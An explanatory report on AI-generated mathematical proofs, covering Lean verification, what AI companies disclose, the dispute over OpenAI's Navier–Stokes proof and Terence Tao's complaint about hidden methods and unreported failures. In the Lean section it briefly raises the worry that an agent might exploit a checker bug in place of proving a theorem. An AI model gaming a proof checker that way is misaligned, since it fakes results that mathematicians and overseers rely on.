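# Mathematicians' Complaint That AI Companies Hide How Their Models Prove Theorems

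## Background: AI-generated proofs and what a company can disclose about them

An AI-generated proof is a mathematical proof that a language model has worked out. Language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, models were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades. AI companies generally publish the proofs, but how much else they should publish is in dispute. In September 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), complained that the companies would not say how their models reach new results and did not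 report the problems their models fail to solve.

Three announcements led up to the complaint. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model it uses internally and has not released had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), he credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. At the start of August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had reached on open problems in fields from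 sphere packing to group theory.

### How a model produces a proof

Someone gives the model a prompt, which may contain only the problem or also include definitions, earlier papers and hints. The model then writes a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, does calculations and abandons attempts that fail. Finally, it writes its answer, which is usually all that readers see.

Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, carried out this loop by hand in October 2025. He wanted to know whether a widely used optimization method, which Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983, always settles on the lowest point of the function it is minimizing. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained some correct steps. Ryu checked each proof and put the correct steps into the next prompt. Quanta Magazine reports that he proved a simplified case after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full theorem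 a few days later. The finished proof does not show which steps came from ChatGPT, so readers know roughly how the work was divided only because Ryu described it.

Company staff also help the models. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after expert feedback. They also set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT to check the proofs and improve their style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI described this as "limited human supervision". That may be fair, but the phrase covers several different kinds of help, and a mathematician judging what the model can do alone would want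 to know which kind each problem got.

Larger efforts use many agents, which are running copies of a model that each work through many steps on their own, using tools such as code and search. OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and later passed the most useful ideas from each group into new prompts. Such an effort leaves many partial chains of thought instead of a single one, along with the messages that the agents sent each other.

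Someone still has to turn the output into a paper. For the August results, people at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. A theorem and its proof written in such a language are called a formalization. A formalization has to include the steps that ordinary papers leave for a trained reader to fill in, or call on a library that includes them, so it can be very long. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, came out in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the entire proof.

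If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, that is extremely strong evidence for the statement as written in Lean, but it doesn't show that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives an example. The claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the claim as a well-formed statement and reject any attempted proof. A mistake in the other direction would do more harm, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

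An expert can spot the Fermat slip in two lines of code, but other statements take far longer to read. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement relies on take up around 5,600 lines, and when the Xena post was written, its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Some Lean code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. This was true for around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

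The same post proposes questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four of them for Alpöge's proof within a day:

1. Is the formal statement right? The Riemann hypothesis already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had vetted its wording.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
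3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

A proof can also pass the checks by assuming its own conclusion as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) rules this out by listing every axiom the main theorems use, and the list contains only Lean's three standard ones. The extra checkers matter because the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked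 to. He wrote one of two checkers that have now been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

Once those tests are done, a stranger can believe the theorem without trusting the company. No human referee could offer that assurance for a proof of this size. But the code doesn't show whether the model found the key idea unaided or took it from a hint in the prompt, or how many other problems the same model tried.

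### What mathematicians expect of an author

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the customary rules. It is by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They cite the papers in which its ideas first appeared. When the work is important, they travel to explain it in seminars and conference talks, and answer questions from colleagues. The June 2026 *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, adds that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof.

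AI-generated proofs make these rules harder to follow, because the person who wrote the prompt may not understand the resulting proof. In August OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten results but declined to claim human authorship, which it said would misrepresent how the results were produced. A company can therefore meet the rule on responsibility while leaving other people to meet the rule on understanding later.

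None of the rules requires authors to say how they found the proof. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, contrasts this with experimental science, where a paper must describe the set-up that produced the results; mathematicians traditionally ask whether readers can check the proof. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that because proof protected mathematics from the reproducibility crisis that hit psychology and medicine, the field never had much reason to treat research conduct as a central concern.

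Failed attempts are the clearest case, since mathematicians have rarely published their own. Someone who spends three years on a conjecture and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing about it, and colleagues do not regard the silence as misconduct. One reader made a similar objection to Woit, saying that nobody expects human inspiration to be reproducible. The objection has some force, because part of what mathematicians now want from AI companies goes beyond what they have asked of each other. But a company can run one model on a long list of problems in a few days, and the failures, unlike one person's abandoned notebooks, then form a countable record of what the model can do.

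### What a company can disclose

A company with a new theorem has nine separate things it could make public.

1. The proof, written out in ordinary mathematical prose. AGMAI asks for a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements, because model output can be so wordy and so full of non-standard terms that hardly anyone can read it.

2. The formalization. This helps outsiders most when it includes a short file that states the theorem separately, so that they can compare what the code proves with what the paper claims.

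3. The provenance of the ideas, whether they came from earlier papers, users' unpublished work or human hints. Two of the August results drew on recent papers without properly citing them, according to mathematicians in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said the sphere-packing proof hinged on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Both results had Lean code, which could not have settled the matter either way.

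4. The prompts and the human help. For First Proof, OpenAI added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". That is useful, though it is a reconstruction and not a log.

5. The chain of thought. A company can release the full text or a reasoning summary, a shortened account in its place. OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought for the unit distance proof, and for the August results it published a model's narration of its thinking. With a shortened version, readers cannot tell what is missing.

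6. The time and cost. OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the small chunks of text by which companies bill for a model's work) needed to find the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for its Sol model. Even this simple figure caused confusion. Scientific American took it as the total for all ten results, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it as the price of each. The wording favours the total. It does not cover the human work on the manuscripts, or any problems on which the model got nowhere.

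7. The negative results, meaning the problems that the model was given and did not solve. There is a good precedent. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and gradually improve programs, on 67 problems. They reported the full tally, as Quanta Magazine relates: AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Willison noticed that OpenAI's August announcement had no such count. A company can also rerun a model on a problem it has already solved and publish how often it succeeds, which OpenAI did for unit distance.

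8. The training data, the text from which the model learned. Woit wants companies to disclose it because questions of priority can turn on it. If a mathematician's unpublished work has entered the training data, a model might reproduce the idea without anyone at the company realizing.

9. Access to the model. Outsiders who can run a model can give it the same problem, or harder ones, and count the failures for themselves. With an internal model they have only the company's account, and AGMAI would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on such models altogether. Access has limits of its own, since a model's output varies from one run to the next and few mathematicians could pay to repeat an effort that took thousands of agents.

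## What OpenAI said about its Navier–Stokes proof, and what stayed in dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a Lean formalization, and an account of how its agents had worked. Two outside mathematicians had been using OpenAI's products on closely related problems, and one of them had publicly questioned the proof's origins the night before. OpenAI replied that nobody at the company had seen their work. It added that data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

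### The problem and its forcing term

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid in three dimensions they read:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own momentum along, and causes most of the mathematical difficulty. The term νΔu smooths out differences in velocity. The forcing term, f, stands for any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians want to know whether viscosity always keeps the flow smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. They call the second outcome a blowup or a singularity.

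In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement, which lists four alternatives. Proving any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those two settings. For these, the solver may add an outside force if it is smooth, meaning that it can be differentiated any number of times.

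C is hard because the force f must stay smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that any incompressible flow satisfies the equation if f is defined as whatever is left over. Anyone can therefore write down a flow that blows up, but the leftover force will normally blow up too, and the example then proves nothing of interest. OpenAI's theorem gives a flow that blows up while its leftover force stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest, the force acts only within a bounded region, and the total kinetic energy stays bounded while the speed grows without bound. This establishes C, and a periodic version establishes D.

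Many experts had in mind the problem without the external force f. They usually leave f out, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, because they assumed that a blowup would be the same with or without it. The magazine expected some of them to call the result a loophole. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) correctly responds that the official statement always included the forced version, and OpenAI did solve the problem as Fefferman posed it. But a forced blowup doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down through its own motion alone.

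There is also some evidence that OpenAI's type of flow needs the force. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, cite a September theorem by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol. It shows that a shrinking vortex core that is symmetric about an axis stays regular, under certain bounds, if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smooth. A force of zero is analytic, so a core within those bounds cannot blow up without a force.

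An answer to the unforced question came from Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On November 20, they announced an unforced blowup that they had reached with heavy use of AI, as Tao (2026) noted that day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the pair had not yet released the numerical calculation on which their 79-page paper depends.

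### The route through the forcing term

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the approach that uses the forcing term. Córdoba works at Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Martínez-Zoroa at CUNEF University. Most specialists at the time simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved bounds on the errors. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Martínez-Zoroa developed methods without computers in his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. By 2023 the two had proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, under a rough force.

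Their method builds a solution in layers. It starts from a smooth flow and adds a small, localized ripple of much shorter wavelength. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the flow. Just before the blowup, as Tao (2026) explains, the ripple becomes the dominant motion, and the next, finer ripple can grow on top of it. Infinitely many layers make what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", and their sum has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, which kept the pair from meeting Clay's condition. With a third mathematician, Zheng, they extended the construction to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again under a force that was not fully smooth, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026).

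Alpöge and Buckmaster took up this programme with the help of language models and made the force smooth for three sets of equations, including Euler. They released their papers late on September 7. That night Tao (2026) wrote on his blog, What's new, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that mathematicians now widely expected Navier–Stokes to blow up under a smooth force too, and probably without one. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

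The history section of the manuscript OpenAI released on September 8 names neither man. Five days later, Popular AI wrote that the paper placed its construction in a line of work that includes theirs, so OpenAI seems to have added the credit between those dates.

How much the proof itself draws on their work is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied on it heavily. The flow in OpenAI's paper is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height a little more slowly, like τ^(1/2−h), where h is less than 1/100. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), but it occupies so little space that its energy still tends to zero. The leftover force blows up in the ring where the vortex joins the calmer fluid outside. The proof fills this ring with small oscillating pulses, which move momentum in a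 way that cancels the singular part of that force. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the surrounding flow makes it grow, and viscosity eventually damps it.

Both constructions use a large flow to amplify ripples at ever smaller scales. In the cascade, each ripple becomes the next stage of the flow and hardly acts back on the earlier stages, whereas OpenAI's pulses are useful only because they act back on the vortex. The step that makes the force smooth therefore looks like a different idea. Lei and Ren, who have rewritten the whole proof, credit OpenAI with two of the ideas they reuse. OpenAI more clearly owes its strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown that working on the forcing term was promising. OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about how the company came to take that approach.

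### OpenAI's account of the effort

OpenAI said it had been training a new internal model since August 28 and was still training it when it published the proof. On Tuesday, September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they decided to try the model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other major ones.

The agents could search a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Some groups were given alternatives A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others were given C and D. This matters for the dispute because a group with alternative C would have known from the start that a smooth force was allowed.

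The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The agents proved that the equations can. OpenAI says nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours. The company released the result as a separate 57-page manuscript, which Lei and Ren list in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026).

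After the Euler result, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into their prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pool the results for the next round of prompts. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model with more training. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

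If the Euler group started with the first agents, only about 38 hours were left when it finished. In that time, people at OpenAI chose which problem to concentrate on, decided to reuse the Euler proof and arranged for the groups to share ideas. A mathematician who did this for a team of students would expect some credit. OpenAI does not say how many people took part or how closely they followed the work. The manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an unnamed Belgian researcher objects that this hides who contributed the strategy, the intermediate steps and the final argument.

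### Tokens and cost

OpenAI published totals for the whole effort and for Navier–Stokes. It did not publish a price, but Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million tokens.

| | Messages between agents | Output tokens | Cost at Astra's public rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
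| Everything else | 2.2 million | 170 billion | $8.5 million |
| Total | 4.9 million | 300 billion | $15 million |

The $6.5 million is consistent with the estimate of several million dollars that Quanta Magazine quotes from Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. The figure is still rough, because the internal model is more capable than Astra and may cost more to run, while a public price normally includes a margin that OpenAI would not charge itself. It also leaves out the cost of the text the agents read, the model's training and the staff's time. Even so, the proof cost several times the prize it could have won. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

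OpenAI explains the second row of the table the least. More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler result accounts for very little of that. At the average rate of the Navier–Stokes agents, the hundred agents that worked on Euler for 50 hours would have used one or two billion tokens. OpenAI does not list the other problems or say how far the agents got on each. Tao complained about this kind of omission the same day.

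### Buckmaster's statement

Buckmaster posted his statement with the papers just before midnight on September 7. He and Alpöge had worked together for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster described the project as a personal collaboration with no official involvement from either employer. Progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained the Euler blowup with a smooth force. They had checked it in Lean by August 22 and were trying to turn the models' barely readable proof into a proper paper. They released everything early after learning that word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

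He spoke to Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician twice on September 6. By his account, they told him an internal model had proved a Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force. This alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach and did not believe a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone.

He also wrote that they showed him a prompt and told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and that Bubeck had told Alpöge there was "very little human input". As colleagues sent Bubeck corrections during the call, it emerged that a whole team had been at work, that it had started with the unforced problem and set the model easier ones such as Euler, and that Codex had written the prompt Buckmaster saw. The account OpenAI published two days later confirms much of this, including the easier problems and the use of Codex. If Buckmaster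 reports the call accurately, the first description of the process was badly incomplete.

Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for Anthropic. He wrote that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) and other outlets reported these remarks as his allegations, and Quanta Magazine noted that the parties gave different versions of the conversation.

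The most serious question concerned Codex, into which Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He wrote that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used their data, and said he was not accusing anyone.

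### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, and says it realized only later that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." By OpenAI's account, it contacted the two mathematicians after finishing the proof and the Lean check, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered to release the results at the same time and to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. It then learned that their result was for forced Euler, and it recognizes their priority for that result. It says it also offered to show them all the prompts it had used and, later, the proof.

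OpenAI denies the central charge, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was made public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told a press briefing, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." His statement covers the agents' instructions but not the data the model had already learned from, and OpenAI acknowledges on its page that it cannot rule out an indirect contribution from de-identified data.

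OpenAI also argues that the proofs differ. Once he could see the pair's work, Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different." The Euler proofs clearly differ, since OpenAI's fluid has no outside force and the pair's does. The evidence on Navier–Stokes is more mixed. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both teams also use a swirling flow that is symmetric about an axis, although the pulses in OpenAI's paper seem to serve a different purpose from the ripples in a cascade. A difference in technique would make copying less likely, but it could not rule out a smaller influence, because a model might have learned from the drafts that a proof with smooth forcing was feasible and then found its own method.

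The rumour alone may have been very useful. Willison compares it to computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it. A research group that hears a problem has been solved knows that a search can succeed, and can justify spending millions of dollars on it. OpenAI has been open about this part of the story. Mathematicians have always worked faster when they heard a rival was close, but none of them could assign 10,000 agents to the problem that same week.

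The published record does not show whether an email from Buckmaster influenced OpenAI's move to Navier–Stokes. On September 3, he told a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him and Alpöge. He did not name the problem, but he specialises in fluid equations, and OpenAI's paper cites earlier work of his on Navier–Stokes. By OpenAI's figures, the Euler result came on about September 3 or 4, before the move to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gives that result as the reason for the move, which is a plausible explanation on its own.

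### Whether the Codex sessions entered training

OpenAI's rules allow it to train on some users' data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that, by default, the company does not train on what business users and API customers (who connect their own software to the models) put into its products. Popular AI notes that OpenAI may train on data from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Buckmaster said that he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but his statement does not specify what type of account he and Alpöge had or what data settings they had chosen.

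The dates also allow for the possibility that the new model was trained on the pair's Codex data. The Euler breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI began training the model, and the pair had been using Codex on related problems well before then. OpenAI has not said whether any user data went into the model or, if so, when it collected that data. The same question applies to the later versions OpenAI brought in during the effort.

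OpenAI separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using them for training, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence*. Because of these privacy measures, the company may be unable to check by name whether a person's sessions are in the training data.

The phrase "helped improve our models" is also unclear. A company can train a model to predict the text of conversations, which may leave traces of particular passages in the model. It can turn users' projects into practice problems, so that the model learns to solve similar tasks without storing anyone's words. Or it can use little more than users' ratings of answers. These methods carry very different risks for someone with an unpublished proof, and Willison complained that AI companies do not explain which one they mean.

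On September 13, Popular AI found no evidence that the model had trained on the pair's private work. Later mathematical papers have clarified how the proof works, but neither they nor the Lean code can show what the model trained on.

### Which records would settle it

Buckmaster and Alpöge could provide the simplest evidence by publishing their account types and training settings. If these excluded their data from training throughout the year, OpenAI's own rules would have kept the drafts out of training. The remaining question would be whether the company had followed those rules.

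If the settings allowed training, OpenAI could search the training data for mathematics from the drafts, such as an unusual lemma or distinctive notation, which filtering out names would not remove. Neither side would want to hand its files to the other, so an independent reviewer could compare the drafts with the data under a confidentiality agreement. The search would have to include any practice problems OpenAI had made from user sessions, because these might not repeat the original text. A match would show that the drafts had entered training, but not that the model needed them.

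The question of steering requires different records. Dated prompts would show when a group first received alternative C, whether anyone at OpenAI suggested a method or only passed on the agents' findings, and what Codex put into the later rounds. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts but left them out of its published account, so other mathematicians cannot check them. A log of how the company assigned its agents would date the move to Navier–Stokes to the hour, which would help in assessing the email of September 3.

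The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so a list of the pages they opened, taken from their records, would show whether and when they had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Nobody could read all 2.7 million messages, but searching them for the first mention of the pulses might show whether the idea grew out of the Euler proof, came from a paper or appeared with no visible source. Even with no visible source, the idea could still have come from training.

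The most direct test would be to repeat the effort with a model that had never trained on user data. A similar proof from the same prompts would show that the drafts were unnecessary. A failure would be much weaker evidence that they were needed, since another run might have succeeded, and each attempt would cost millions of dollars.

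## Tao's complaint about hidden methods and unreported failures

On September 8, the day OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao posted a four-part thread on Mastodon criticizing AI companies for refusing "to disclose their negative results, or reveal the process" behind their solutions. This criticism is part of the thread's longer argument about how mathematicians find problems worth working on.

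### The argument of the thread

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians pose open problems mainly because working on them develops the field.
2. Few problems do this well. Most are too easy, too hard or unconnected to anything else.
3. To pick out the good ones, mathematicians need to know which problems AI can already solve.
4. Outsiders cannot tell, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies do not reveal their failures and methods.
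5. Good problems are becoming scarce, and even a rumour that someone is working on one can draw a huge AI effort onto it.
6. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves, which would do the field lasting damage.

The companies' silence is only one cause of the problem. Tao also writes that AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, so mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to find promising new problems there. This would be true even if the companies published everything.

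### Good problems as a scarce resource

Tao argues that mathematics could run short of fruitful problems even though there are infinitely many problems, just as a region surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can pose a new open problem by asking for the digit of pi at position 10^(10^10), but nobody would learn anything from the answer. A fruitful problem shows some sign of connecting to other questions. It is also hard enough, relative to known techniques, that people learn from attempting it, but not hopeless.

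Two days later, in another thread, Tao explained why the attempt matters. Mathematicians have long played down the playful side of their work and stressed solving designated problems, partly to impress funders. He called this a "polite fiction" that did little harm while people had to explore to solve anything. An AI tool can go straight to the solution, but mathematicians then lose the "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". He has also compared this to a hike to a waterfall, where someone who could jump straight there would miss everything else along the path.

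The loss of "new targets" is the one that makes problems scarce. If mathematicians find new problems by working on old ones, a tool that skips that work uses up problems without replacing them. In the research behind the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's Euler result raised an obvious next question (whether the force could be smooth) and gave other mathematicians a method to try on other equations.

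Some answers are valuable however they are found. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make the many number theory theorems that assume it unconditional. People can also study a proof after a model has found it, as Lei and Ren did when they rewrote OpenAI's Navier–Stokes argument, so the loss is only partial. But people who rewrite a proof start with an approach that works, and have less reason to try the ones that fail, where they might have noticed something new. A student also gets less credit for explaining a known proof than for finding one.

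Tao's claim that people are now mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion" is probably too strongly worded. A month later, in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) said that the difficulty of mathematical problems has no upper limit and that the frontiers of the subject will always expand. Both statements can be true if AI solves good problems faster than new ones appear. Tao gives no figures for either rate, so the claim of scarcity rests on an expert's impression of his field, which is worth taking seriously, though others could reasonably disagree.

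AI might also help to refill the supply. On September 5, Tao suggested that companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than a solution. Training a model to do this would be harder. As he points out in his slides, mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof but disagree on which mathematics is fruitful, and AI does much worse on tasks where success is subjective.

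### The boundary between what AI can and cannot solve

Mathematicians used to judge a problem's difficulty largely by how earlier attempts had gone. If several experts had failed, the problem was probably hard. An adviser could use that history to choose a thesis problem that a student might solve in a few years, before anyone else did. The history is now much less useful for predicting whether a model could solve the same problem in a weekend.

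Tao distinguishes "AI-feasible" problems from "AI-hard" ones but says the two are mixed together, with no clear frontier between them. He says AI-hard problems certainly exist, because difficulty is unbounded and some problems are undecidable, meaning that no method can settle them. In his slides, he calls AI's abilities "extremely jagged", even within mathematics, so an adviser can't assume that a model that settled a famous conjecture will also settle a related, less famous one.

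Some of this uncertainty probably comes from what the companies don't disclose. Anyone can test a public model, and some people have done so systematically, but these tests show only the least that AI can do, because the companies' internal models are stronger. OpenAI, for example, has not said how far its agents got on most of the other problems they tried during the Navier–Stokes effort. On September 8, the record of those attempts was probably among the best evidence of what AI could and couldn't do.

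Tao's word "refusal" is more accurate about negative results than about methods. By the time he wrote, OpenAI had published partial accounts of how it reached the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results. But its August and September releases included very little about failures, and nothing like the full tally that Tao and his colleagues had given for AlphaEvolve.

Tao is right to ask for methods and failures together, because each is hard to interpret alone. A model might fail on a problem when given an hour and only the problem statement, then succeed with a thousand agents and a good hint. A list of failures that omits the time, the prompts and the number of attempts would therefore make some problems look harder than they are. And if an employee supplied the main idea of a proof, a mathematician who sees only the proof will overestimate what the model can do alone.

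### Rumours and secrecy

Tao argues that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a massive AI effort, which may solve the problem before the original project has reached its full potential. He was evidently thinking of Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI says a rumour prompted its work.

This is a single, unusual case. The rumour revealed that someone had apparently solved a Millennium problem, but the problems themselves had been public for 26 years. No company is likely to spend millions of dollars on a doctoral student's idea about an obscure question. The student has more to fear from a company that runs a model over hundreds of open questions at once and happens to include the student's question.

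There is some evidence of harm to less famous projects. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, Tao said in October that an OpenAI release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects. He also warned that AI solutions could discourage people from sharing problems they hoped to pursue. This harm is closer to the danger he described in his thread than the Navier–Stokes race was, since few of those researchers would have been working on a problem with a million-dollar prize.

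Tao says that secrecy would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science", though mathematicians have sometimes kept their work secret. In the sixteenth century Niccolò Tartaglia hid his method for solving cubic equations, because mathematicians of the time built reputations by beating each other in public contests. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. But these cases also support Tao's reasoning, because they show that mathematicians share ideas only when they benefit from doing so. Sharing has usually been fairly safe, since a colleague who heard an idea at a seminar would need months to do much with it. It is much less safe if a stranger with enough computing power needs only days.

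So far it is hard to tell whether mathematicians have become more secretive, because a researcher who keeps quiet leaves no trace. At least one group has moved toward openness. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, with precise statements, motivation and references, partly inspired by discussions on Tao's own blog. But contributors to such a list choose to give their problems away, and Tao is worried about the problems that researchers hope to solve themselves. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, wrote that mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs, which suggests that he also considers the threat real. Someone could test the prediction by counting how many papers still end with a list of open questions, or how many talks describe unfinished work.

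### Which harms disclosure would cure

Publishing failures would make the boundary clearer, at least for the problems that companies have tried. An adviser who saw that a strong model had worked on a question for a month without progress could more confidently give that question to a student.

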